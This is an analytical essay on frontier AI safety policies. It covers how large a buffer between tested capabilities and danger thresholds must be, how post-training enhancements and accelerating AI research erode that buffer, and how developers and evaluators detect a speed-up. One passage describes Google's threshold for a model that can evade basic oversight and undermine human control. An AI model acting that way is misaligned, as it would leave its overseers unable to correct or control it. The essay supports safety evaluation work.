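In its October 2024 revision, Anthropic concluded that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict "the precise buffer we should require" between current models and a threshold. It still considered a precise buffer worth working towards. In the meantime, it replaced the figure with two general requirements. Its tests had to match the effort of a likely attacker, and its staff had to estimate informally how further training and research would change the results.

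The main obstacle is that nobody can reliably convert test scores into effective compute. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can pass 80% of a set of tasks. If 6x more effective compute raises the pass rate by 15 percentage points, a 6x buffer requires an alarm at 65%. If it raises the pass rate by 50 points, the alarm should be at 30%. Anthropic's 50% mark would be right only if the increase were 30 points, and its 2023 policy contains no calculation to support that or any other rate.

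Evaluators could try to measure the rate by testing a series of smaller models and extending the curve. But no model has yet reached the threshold, so the curve may bend in the range they haven't tested. The rate may also differ between skills, so one measured on coding tasks might be wrong for laboratory biology. The threshold is often vague too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives the example of a model that can "meaningfully" increase an amateur's ability to cause harm by helping them build a biological weapon. Until someone defines "meaningfully", evaluators can't measure how far a model is from that threshold.

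*What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, estimates that 10 times more effective compute improves a model by about one standard deviation of human performance, "with big error bars". The estimate rests partly on exam results for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were perhaps 10x to 30x apart in effective compute. By this rough conversion, a 6x buffer equals about 0.8 of a standard deviation, enough to take a model from the level of an average exam candidate to one who beats 78% of candidates. If the two models were 30x apart, the same buffer would equal only about half a standard deviation. An evaluator couldn't use either figure to set the pass mark on a test of hacking or virology.

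In early 2025 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy offered funding for research on this problem. It warned that the field did not yet understand the way many capabilities scale or how post-training enhancements would affect performance, and it described capability tests as closer to snapshots than to guides to future development. A buffer is a forecast of how much a model's capabilities will improve after a test, so it depends on the kind of knowledge Open Philanthropy found missing.

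### How much later enhancements add

The last factor in the buffer rule, E, is the hardest to estimate. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for it, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training computation to match the improvement from an enhancement. They defined it in steps:

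1. Take a model trained with an amount of computation C and measure its score without the enhancement.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the score again.
3. Estimate C′, the training computation that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

For example, Toolformer was a small model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation to train. The compute-equivalent gain on those tests was therefore more than 20x, and the fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much computation as the original training.

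Davidson and colleagues worked from published results and ran no experiments of their own. Most of the enhancements they studied gave gains of more than 5x, and some more than 20x. The table lists a few of their estimates.

| Enhancement | Gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20x on some tests | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
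| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9x on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26x on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| An agent that plans, acts and learns from its mistakes | Over 10x on a coding test | None | About 80 times higher |
| Better selection among many coding solutions (AlphaCode) | About 6x on a coding test | About 0.45% | Less than twice as high |

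On these figures, a single enhancement found after a test could use up a whole 6x buffer. The higher running costs offer little protection, because someone who needs a model to do one dangerous task pays them only once.

But E covers only what the evaluators missed. If they already prompt a model to reason step by step, the test result includes that 9x, so the buffer doesn't need to include it again. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommended testing with the best enhancements available and treating the result as a lower limit on what the model could do. New methods can still add a lot to old ones. Training the answer-picking model on feedback about each reasoning step, instead of only the final answer, added about another 8x over the earlier version.

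The estimates may also be too high. Researchers tend to publish the tests on which their method does best. A gain can also look large because extra training barely helps on a particular test, rather than because the enhancement is powerful. One combination of fine-tuning and majority voting had an estimated gain of 1,200,000x in mathematics, and Davidson and colleagues considered some estimates of this kind implausible. Most enhancements also help with only a narrow range of tasks. A calculator improves a model's arithmetic but probably not its ability to plan an attack, whereas more training tends to improve almost everything.

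The same paper is also the best evidence on whether gains multiply. Davidson and colleagues suspected that enhancements for the same task have diminishing returns, so combining several gives much less than the product of their separate gains. But they also noted that larger models often benefit more from an enhancement than smaller ones do, and they had too little data to settle the matter. A later attempt to predict such gains, *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, also found the data insufficient. It raised doubts about the compute-equivalent gain itself and called for direct experiments on tests of dangerous capabilities.

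Since 2023 the most important enhancement has been reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compared OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. On a test of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much training computation to match o1. Across several tests and pairs of models, reasoning training improved performance as much as a 1x to 100x increase in training computation would have, with a central estimate of about 10x. It probably added less than 20% to the computation used to train the models.

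Epoch AI considered its estimates highly uncertain. It had to guess which older model each reasoning model was based on, and part of the gain came from letting the model reason for longer when answering. Mathematics improved a great deal, but about a tenth of the benchmarks it examined showed essentially no improvement. Even so, the central estimate is larger than either company's 6x buffer, and this enhancement was much more general than a calculator.

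Reasoning training also shows that progress can arrive in steps larger than the testing interval. A company with a 4x rule plans to test at 4x and again at 16x, but an idea worth 10x can take a model from 3x to 30x with no version in between to test. The size of the largest single step then matters more than the official interval. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that every frontier company regularly finds improvements, many worth about 1.2x, some about 2x, and once in a while one worth about 10x. Ten 1.2x improvements are enough to use up a 6x buffer, but the company has time to test along the way, which it does not have with a single 10x improvement.

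Davidson and colleagues pointed out that a developer could reduce its need for a buffer by monitoring requests to its model and blocking risky enhancements. This works only while the developer controls the model. If someone steals a copy, they can keep improving it for years, so E has to cover much more than the few months until the next test.

### The EU's safety margin

European rules also require a safety buffer, but they define it more broadly. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice must set measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached, according to the text quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must also apply a safety margin suited to that risk. The margin has to allow for improvements in the model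 after the assessment, errors in the assessment such as weak elicitation, and safeguards that might fail or be bypassed.

The buffer rule covers only the first of these. It assumes that evaluators know the model's effective compute on the day of the test. If their estimate could be too low by a factor of 2, the buffer needs to be twice as large, so 7.5x becomes 15x. The Code is right to include this error, which may well be larger than the growth between two tests. But it lets each developer choose the size of the margin, and developers lack the same evidence that Anthropic lacked when it abandoned its 6x buffer for that reason.

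### When a developer can't show the distance

If evaluators can't say how far a model is from a threshold, the company still has to decide how to treat it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required staff to make the case that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold, even with foreseeable improvements in widely available enhancements. The case had to leave some headroom in case a customer fine-tuned the model or a thief stole it in the months after testing. If staff couldn't make the case, Anthropic would treat the model as though it had passed the threshold, apply the stronger safeguards, and test again to confirm that the model didn't need the level above those.

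This approach replaces a fixed buffer with one that grows with the company's uncertainty. If the tests are poor, the company has to add safeguards earlier. Anthropic expected that there could be a long period in which it could neither show that a model was close to a threshold nor rule out the risk. Early safeguards are expensive, and Anthropic thought its next security standard would require roughly 5% to 10% of its employees to work on security and related tasks. That cost gives a company a good reason to improve its tests, but also a reason to accept a weak argument that a model is safe.

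The approach also depends on stronger safeguards being available. If Anthropic needed them but couldn't implement them immediately, it would use temporary measures, such as blocking some of the model's answers or storing the model on an isolated network. Until the required security was ready, it would not train any other model with the same amount of effective compute or more.

One of Google's thresholds includes a similar doubt. Under version 3.1, a model reaches the level for stealth and situational awareness when it understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight so well that Google "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control without further safeguards. Google must then periodically assess the remaining risk, including the risk from its own high-risk internal uses.

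## What faster progress does to intervals and buffers

If AI progress speeds up, a safety buffer that was large enough can become too small, even if the tests and thresholds stay the same. With the interval and buffer that Anthropic chose in 2023, and a month for testing, a speed-up of about 37% is enough to make the buffer too small.

### The old pace

Anthropic estimates that the effective compute of frontier models grew about 35x a year between 2018 and 2024 (4.2x from computation, 2.8x from algorithms and 3x from post-training). The first two figures come from published research by Epoch AI.

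Growth like this compounds, so the time a model takes to grow by some factor K depends on logarithms:

months to grow by a factor K = 12 × ln K ÷ ln g

Here g is the yearly growth factor and ln is the natural logarithm. At g = 35, growing 4x takes 12 × ln 4 ÷ ln 35 = 12 × 1.386 ÷ 3.555 = 4.7 months, and growing 6x takes 6.0 months.

Suppose a company starts a full round of tests each time its model grows 4x, needs a month to finish each round, and has a 6x buffer. At 35x a year, the model grows 1.34x in a month (the twelfth root of 35). Between the start of one round and the end of the next, it grows 4 × 1.34 = 5.4x, which is within the buffer.

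This illustration combines the 6x buffer from Anthropic's 2023 policy with the month of testing from its 2025 policy. It also assumes that the 4x trigger counts every kind of progress and that the tests already include the best post-training enhancements.

### Twice the pace

If progress doubles in pace, two years of gains happen in one year, so the yearly factor is 35 × 35 = 1,225x. Anthropic rounds this to about 1,000x and used that figure to define its threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

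At that pace, a model grows 4x in 2.3 months and 6x in 3.0 months. It also grows 1.81x during the month of testing, so it grows 7.2x from the start of one round to the end of the next, which exceeds the 6x buffer.

For example, if the alert threshold is 100 units of effective compute and the capability threshold is 600, a model tested at 99 triggers no alert, and its next round of testing starts at 396. At the old pace of progress, it reaches 533 by the time the results are ready. At double the pace, it passes 600 about three weeks into the round and reaches 716 by the end. The company therefore has a model over the capability threshold for roughly nine days before it gets the results.

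The interval between tests leaves only 1.5x of the buffer for the month of testing, so the buffer fails once growth exceeds 1.5x a month. That is about 130x a year, or 1.37 times the old pace, which is well below the rate that Anthropic regarded as a dramatic acceleration.

### When only the algorithms speed up

Automating AI research is unlikely to speed up every source of progress equally, because a company can use a better algorithm almost immediately, while new chips and data centres take years to build. If algorithms improve three times as fast and nothing else changes, the yearly gain from algorithms rises from 2.8x to 2.8³, or about 22x, and total growth rises to 4.2 × 22 × 3, or about 277x a year.

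If algorithmic progress becomes three times as fast, the overall pace rises by only 58%, but a model then grows 4x in 3.0 months. By the end of the month of testing, it has grown 6.4x, slightly more than the buffer allows. Algorithms improving only 2.3 times as fast as before would use up the whole buffer.

| Pace of progress | Growth in a year | Time to grow 4x | 4x interval plus a month of testing | Growth in six months |
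|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2024 estimate | 35x | 4.7 months | 5.4x | 5.9x |
| Algorithms three times as fast | 277x | 3.0 months | 6.4x | 17x |
| Everything twice as fast | 1,225x | 2.3 months | 7.2x | 35x |

### Compute triggers and calendar triggers

If a model is tested after every 4x increase, faster progress shortens the time between tests but doesn't change the size of the increase. If it is tested every six months, the increase between tests grows as progress speeds up. At double the old pace, it reaches 35x, just short of the 36x needed to cross a 6x buffer twice.

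A company that uses both triggers tests at whichever comes first. When growth is faster than 16x a year, as it is at every pace in the table, the 4x trigger comes before the six-month one. The 4x trigger works only if the company measures all of its progress. Anthropic's 2025 trigger left out post-training, which Anthropic estimated made up about a third of growth. With that share, a model that has grown 4x by the official measure has actually grown about 7.4x. At double the old pace, the model reaches that point in 3.4 months, before the six-month trigger would apply, and has grown more than 13x by the end of testing.

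One response is to keep the 6x buffer and test more often. At double the old pace, the company would have to start a new round after every 3.3x increase, or about every two months, and its evaluators would spend half their time on full rounds. At triple the pace, they would have to start a new round every month and test without a break. At about six times the pace, a model would cross the entire buffer during a single month of testing, so no interval would be short enough.

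Safeguards also take time to build. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) use the term "adaptation lag" for when safety and governance measures fall behind fast-changing capabilities. They estimate that most of the safety practices a developer would need take more than two years to prepare. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that human and institutional responses may not speed up when AI progress does. A compute trigger can therefore go off at the right capability level and still leave the company too little time to respond.

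### When the pace keeps rising

Each pace considered so far has been constant. If AI systems help build better AI systems, the pace may keep rising, which would make the last interval a poor guide to the next.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) modelled progress after AI systems have taken over all AI research. They tracked software quality, which includes better algorithms and data, and assumed no shortage of computation or data. On their central estimates, software quality first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start, and what would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

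The next table applies the same testing rules to this model, counting only software gains. The third column shows what the company would expect if it assumed growth would continue at the previous interval's average pace.

| Round | Time since the last round began | Growth expected by the end of testing | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 months | 4.8x | 5.1x |
| 2 | 4.6 months | 5.4x | 6.2x |
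| 3 | 2.7 months | 6.7x | 8.9x |
| 4 | 1.6 months | 9.7x | 19x |

The company's estimate is too low every time, and the error grows. In the second round, it expects to stay inside its 6x buffer but exceeds it. The fifth round is due before the fourth has finished. To size its buffer correctly, the company would have to measure the current pace and forecast how quickly it will rise.

A six-month testing schedule looks safe for longer and then fails much more badly. In the same model, software quality grows 2.6x in the first six months, 4.9x in the next six and roughly 150x in the six after that. The last figure is not a realistic forecast, because the equations produce infinite progress after about 19 months. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this is impossible, since researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can run only so fast. But the model's first year is less extreme,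 and a company testing every six months would see little in its first two rounds to suggest that progress was about to speed up so sharply.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) finds a similar pattern under different assumptions. It models progress from an AI system that has automated coding to one that outperforms top human experts in every scientific field. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, and a given amount of it produces ten times as much research progress at the end as at the start. The first half of the progress between the two systems takes about 15 months and the second half about three. A company that tested every three months would test five times in the first half and once in the second.

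### Newer growth estimates

Anthropic's 35x estimate ends in 2024. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training computation for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. The best recent guess for software comes from Anson Ho's February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. After accounting for post-training, Ho estimates that the computation needed to reach the same ability falls about 10x a year.

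Together these give 50x a year, which is close to Anthropic's figure because its estimates for algorithms and post-training multiply to 8.4x. At 50x a year, a model grows 4x in 4.3 months and reaches 5.5x by the end of the month of testing that follows. The 6x buffer still holds, but with only about a week to spare, and a further speed-up of about 24% would break it. If the pace doubled instead, so that 4x growth took half as long, the model would reach 7.7x by the end of testing.

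Ho has little confidence in the 10x figure and gives an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. The next table combines that range with 5x growth in computation.

| Software progress in a year | Total growth in a year | Time to grow 4x | 4x interval plus a month of testing | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 10x | 7.2 months | 4.8x | 3.2x |
| 10x | 50x | 4.3 months | 5.5x | 7.1x |
| 50x | 250x | 3.0 months | 6.3x | 16x |

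The 6x buffer fails if software progress exceeds about 26x a year, a rate within Ho's interval. So the old buffer may be too small at today's pace, even without a speed-up from AI research automation.

The range is hard to narrow mainly because outsiders rarely know how much computation a company used or how good its methods were. Most estimates come from comparing published models that reached similar scores with different amounts of computation. One compared GPT-5 with Grok 4, which was released about a month earlier and used around five times as much computation. Projected over a year, that fivefold difference implied growth of 5¹², or more than 200 million times, which Ho treats as an obvious outlier. Post-training is the hardest part to estimate because companies publish little about it. Ho found no reasoning behind Anthropic's 3x and doubted that the company meant it to be taken seriously.

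A company can use its own training records to measure its growth rate and recalculate its buffer after every round, which is more useful than relying on an industry average.

### How large a speed-up is plausible

The argument for a very large speed-up is that better models could find better algorithms, which would in turn produce better models. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that once AI systems can do all AI research, this loop could run without more chips, because each software improvement would add more or better automated researchers.

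The loop speeds up if r, which economists call the returns to research effort, is above 1, and dies out if r is below 1. When the total research effort to date doubles, software efficiency grows by a factor of 2 to the power r. If r is 2, doubling efficiency takes only 1.4 times as much total effort. Doubled efficiency also doubles the automated workforce, so the next doubling comes sooner. If r is 0.5, doubling efficiency takes four times as much total effort but still only doubles the workforce, so progress slows.

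The evidence weakly suggests that r is above 1. Chan and colleagues use estimates by Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research, with central values from 1.2 to 1.9. In two of these areas, the 90% interval extends below 1. For computer chess, which has the best data, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites an estimate of 0.83. All of these figures describe past research, when humans did the work and computing power usually grew alongside their efforts. Some of the gains attributed to research may have come from the extra computing power, in which case r is lower than estimated.

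Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, a 2025 analysis by Davidson and Tom Houlden, forecasts the effect of the feedback loop. It gives about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years into less than one. In a post about the model, Davidson and Houlden call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers.

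At three times the old pace, a model would grow 4x in about seven weeks and 9.7x by the end of the month of testing that follows. At ten times the pace, it would grow 4x in two weeks, and the company would need a buffer of about 77x to cover that growth and the month of testing. The alarm would then have to sound for models that would have taken about 15 months to reach the threshold at the old pace.

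The main objection is that research needs computing power as well as researchers. A million automated researchers can propose ideas quickly, but they have to share the same chips to test them. According to Chan and colleagues, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, suggests that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If researchers can learn enough from small experiments, computing power is much less of a limit. Nobody yet has the data to tell which case is closer to the truth.

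Ho expects computation to matter for a different reason: some algorithms help far more at large scale than at small scale. One set of experiments compared the modern transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at a small scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times more computation. Part of what looks like fast software progress may therefore come from running a few good ideas on ever more chips, and that part would slow if the supply of chips grew more slowly. This applies less to improvements in training data, which may explain much of the recent progress.

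Training time also limits progress, since a large run can take three months or more, whoever designs it. Eth and Davidson think that developers could get around this, and a post on their paper points out that more efficient algorithms also shorten training runs and experiments. Developers can also keep improving an existing model through post-training. In an analysis published by Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell argues that the need to divide up work among a large workforce and recombine the results could still cap progress after full automation.

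These objections are fairly strong against a tenfold speed-up, but they give much less reason to think a 6x buffer will hold. If computation keeps growing at the old 4.2x a year, the buffer fails once algorithms and post-training improve just 1.6 times as fast as before. Ho leans towards thinking that limited computation will prevent an explosion, but still expects automation to speed up progress. METR's finding that the pace at Anthropic has roughly doubled supports that expectation, although it compares the past year with the year before, not with 2018–2024.

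The old buffer could still work if automation only offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and IFP considers it possible that full automation would just sustain the current trend. It also considers a scenario in which jumps as large as the one from Anthropic's Mythos model, which brought a marked advance in cybersecurity, happen every week or day. A buffer that suits the first case would be useless in the second, and a company has to choose its buffer before it knows which case it faces.

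### Smooth progress that looks sudden

A larger buffer helps only if abilities improve smoothly enough for a test to catch them before they reach a dangerous level. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes that general abilities will improve without large jumps as computation, data and research effort increase, which it calls approximate continuity. It does not assume the same about calendar time. If automating AI research multiplies research effort within a few months, abilities could jump in those months even if they improve no more than expected for that amount of effort.

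Past jumps in model skill support measuring test intervals in effective compute. Google DeepMind searched for tasks on which a model had gone from random guessing to more than 90% correct in a single step of scaling, and found only a few. GPT-3 made such a jump on a set of mathematical word problems, and GPT-4 on a task that researchers had chosen because it misled language models. Each jump came with an increase in training compute of roughly tenfold or more. A company that tested at every 4x increase in effective compute would have had a reasonable chance of catching these skills partway through their rise. If progress ran at double the old pace, effective compute would grow 35x between six-monthly tests, and a company on that schedule could miss the whole rise.

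Even if AI progress is continuous, predictions of it can be imprecise. In one study that Google DeepMind cites, forecasts of average scores across many tasks were off by up to 20 percentage points after a tenfold increase in computation. Scores on individual tasks were even harder to predict. If an alert threshold is only 15 points below a capability threshold, an error of that size could eliminate the buffer.

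Google DeepMind therefore argues that less predictable gains need wider safety margins. It can tolerate some surprises if they are moderate in size, rare, and limited to a narrow skill, because a real attack usually requires several skills at once. Faster progress makes surprises less likely to stay rare. If they come at the same rate for each 4x of growth, doubling the pace doubles the number a company faces each month. The company could respond to a few with emergency work, but Google DeepMind thinks this would take too many resources to sustain. If progress became completely unpredictable, no practical margin would be wide enough.

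A buffer can also fail when progress is smooth. Evaluators often test for an early sign of a dangerous ability and rely on a gap before the ability itself appears. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) warns that this gap may be smaller than expected, so that the ability arrives before the next scheduled test. The sign and the ability may also appear together if both depend on the same skill. Testing more often helps when the gap is small, but it can't provide advance warning if the two appear together.

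Google DeepMind proposes to address the shortage of time by using AI in safety work too, so that preparation speeds up along with capabilities. In the worked example, the 6x buffer would hold at any constant pace if testing sped up by the same factor as progress. If the pace doubled, a round of tests would take two weeks instead of a month, so a model would still grow 1.34x during testing and the total would stay at 5.4x.

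## How a speed-up in AI progress is measured

A company can widen its safety buffer in time only if it notices that AI progress has sped up. To check, it chooses an index of progress, fits a trend to past models, and sees whether new models score above that trend. Frontier models come out a few times a year and their scores are noisy, so it can take about a year of data to be sure that the pace has doubled.

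### Index, baseline and break

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) set out this method so that outsiders could apply the same test to every developer. Its preferred index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks of varying difficulty into one score. A single benchmark stops being useful once models get nearly everything right, but a combined index remains useful as long as some of its benchmarks are still hard.

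The baseline is a straight line fitted to a company's scores over a fixed period, either 2018–2024 or 2024 alone. Its slope, r₀, is the normal pace in points a year. The period is fixed because a moving baseline would hide a gradual speed-up. If the pace rose 20% every year and the baseline moved with it, each year would look only 20% faster than normal, even after nine years, when progress would be about five times as fast.

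The last step compares a company's newest frontier model with one of its earlier ones:

r = (new score − old score) ÷ years between the two releases

The threshold is crossed if r is at least five times r₀ and the two releases are at least three months apart.

Anterola and colleagues applied this method to Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161 when Anthropic published its system card (a report on a model's tests and risks) on 7 April 2026. They compared Mythos with Claude Opus 4.5, which came out on 24 November 2025 and scored 145, because Claude Opus 4.6 was only two months old. The score rose 16 points in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year. In the baseline period, Anthropic took 357 days to make the same gain, or 16.4 points a year. The ratio of the two rates is 2.66, well below 5.

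Each pace in this calculation comes from just two models, so small errors in their scores can noticeably change the ratio. If Mythos's true score were 2 points lower and Opus 4.5's were 2 points higher, the ratio would be 2.0. With the opposite errors, it would be 3.3. The test is also backward-looking, because the research behind Mythos took place before Mythos could help with it. A company could also keep its ratio down by delaying a release, because outsiders often don't know when staff first had access to a model.

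Epoch AI used a method that needs more data but depends less on any one model. It tests whether a single trend fits a series of scores better than one that changes slope partway. Epoch AI tested four metrics this way and found that three had accelerated at about the time reasoning models appeared. A single straight line best fitted the fourth, which came from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that gives models five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI warned that it had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, which limited its ability to detect a change in slope.

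### The developers' acceleration thresholds

Anthropic's current policy treats a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress as one of two ways to reach its threshold for automated research. (The other is a model that could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost.) For Anthropic to consider progress dramatically faster, the pace has to be double both of the following:

- the pace it would expect without significant help from AI
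- the fastest pace it has seen without such help, sustained over at least three model generations

It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and likely that the trend would lead to even greater acceleration.

Suppose Anthropic's models once gained 14 points a year without help from AI, but good ideas have become harder to find, so the company would now expect only 10 without that help. If AI raises the gain to 20 points a year, that is double the expected rate but still below the threshold of 28, which is double the earlier rate.

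Anthropic added the comparison with the fastest past pace in July 2026 to handle cases like this one. If AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, the company thinks there is a strong case for expecting the trend to continue rather than accelerate. This approach is also right for a safety buffer, which has to cover actual growth, whatever the growth would have been without AI. But this was Anthropic's second revision of the definition in about three months, and it conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

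In Anthropic's example of a doubled pace, computation and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow 3x a year, so effective compute grows 9x a year. Doubling the pace fits two years of growth into one, so effective compute grows 9 × 9 = 81x a year, not 18x.

Doubling researchers' output would have a much smaller effect, because researchers aren't the only input. If computation still grows 3x a year, algorithms have to improve 27x a year for total growth to reach 81x. Since 27 is 3³, that means algorithmic progress has to be three times as fast. Algorithmic progress also depends on computation for experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which labour and experiments matter equally, so the speed-up in algorithms is the square root of the increase in labour. Tripling the pace of algorithmic progress then takes nine times as much research labour. Doubling the labour would raise algorithmic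 gains from 3x to only 4.7x a year, and total growth from 9x to 14x, which is about 21% faster.

Google DeepMind has a looser definition. A model reaches Google's first level for research acceleration when its use in AI development has led to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The current framework doesn't specify a multiple, a baseline period or a duration, although the 2024 version gave a tripling of algorithmic progress as an example. The company may use information about its own research to decide, because it doesn't expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. Because the framework sets no figure for outsiders to hold it to, Google could act on a speed-up of 40% or disregard one of 100%.

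OpenAI's threshold is the strictest of the three. A model has to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain this for several months. Anterola and colleagues took their fivefold figure from this threshold because a pace that meets it should meet the others too. They also showed that OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds can represent the same total gain. Three months at five times the normal pace gives 15 months of progress, and a year at double the pace gives 24, so both put the company 12 months ahead of schedule.

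A safety buffer can fail long before AI progress reaches the extreme acceleration these thresholds are meant to identify. The 6x buffer from the earlier worked example fails at 1.37 times the old pace of 35x a year. If effective compute grew at 2.66 times the old pace, the ratio for Mythos, a model's effective compute would grow 8.8x between the start of one round of tests and the end of the next. A company waiting for a fivefold speed-up would not yet have widened its buffer.

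### The pace in late 2026

The clearest speed-up in public data came in 2024. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with growth speeding up by 90% in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and more focus on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts. Since September 2024, Epoch AI has measured frontier scores rising by a steady 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. As of August 2026, its data showed no further speed-up.

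METR tracks a different index, the time horizon: the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. IFP says the time horizon doubles roughly every seven months. Epoch AI found that its growth sped up by 40% in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. The post *METR Time Horizons* puts more recent growth at 10x a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, nearly twice as fast as the seven-month rate.

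Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, which uses different benchmarks and includes unreleased models. In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, the company concluded that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

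In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in use on 15 July were low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The most thorough measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent more than eleven weeks on it, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computation and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that progress had sped up by about 2x compared with March 2024 to October 2025, though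 it would not be surprised by 1.3x or 3x.

The result depends a good deal on which models are included and how the data are analysed. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4x. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

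The measured speed-up also depends on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's published estimate was about 1.7x before METR added newer internal models. The internal models make it hard to argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged pace, as someone could from public models alone. Their inclusion may also explain part of the disagreement with Epoch AI, whose index covers models that outsiders can test.

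METR's figures are good evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up, but they aren't enough to establish whether it has doubled. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold, while the company wrote in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. This dispute matters less for sizing a buffer, because METR's entire main interval, from 1.5x to 2.8x, is above the 1.37x speed-up at which the old 6x buffer fails. However, METR measured from a later baseline than the 2018–2024 pace on which the 1.37x figure is based.

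### How long a doubled pace takes to detect

Suppose the scores of a company's frontier models have been rising by 14 points a year, and the pace doubles to 28. A new model comes out every three months, and the company wants to tell from the scores alone whether the pace has changed.

The answer depends on how noisy the scores are. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 2.8 points wide for o1 and 6.8 points wide for Gemini 3 Pro, which implies a typical error of about 1 to 2 points. Models also scatter around the trend because some releases are more ambitious than others, so a typical distance from the trend of 2 or 3 points is probably more realistic.

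If s is the typical error, d is the time between models in years, and n is the number of new models, the uncertainty in the new slope is:

standard error = s ÷ (d × √(n(n² − 1) ÷ 12))

With four new models and a typical error of 2 points, the standard error of the new slope is 2 ÷ (0.25 × 2.24) = 3.6 points a year. The baseline slope, estimated from eight earlier models, has a standard error of 1.2, which brings the combined standard error to 3.8. The change in slope is 14 points a year, or 3.7 times the combined standard error. By the usual statistical standard, a company needs a ratio of about 2.8 to have an 80% chance of detecting a real change. Three new models would give a ratio of only 2.4, so the company needs four, which takes a year.

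The table gives the same calculation for other levels of noise, and for the smaller speed-up that is enough to break the 6x buffer.

| Typical error in a score | To detect a doubled pace | To detect a pace 37% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3 new models (9 months) | 5 new models (15 months) |
| 2 points | 4 new models (12 months) | 8 new models (24 months) |
| 3 points | 5 new models (15 months) | Not possible with a baseline of eight models |

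These delays assume that the company already knows how noisy its scores are and that the pace changes once and then stays constant. METR's result suggests the delays are about right. After a year at double the pace, with a typical error of 2 points, the 95% interval would run from about 1.5 to 2.5 times the old slope, close to METR's 1.5 to 2.8.

At double the old pace, effective compute grows about 1,225x in a year, almost enough to cross a 6x buffer four times (1,296x). A company that tests at every 4x increase in effective compute would start five rounds of testing in that year, each with a buffer that is too small, while a company that tests every six months would start only two.

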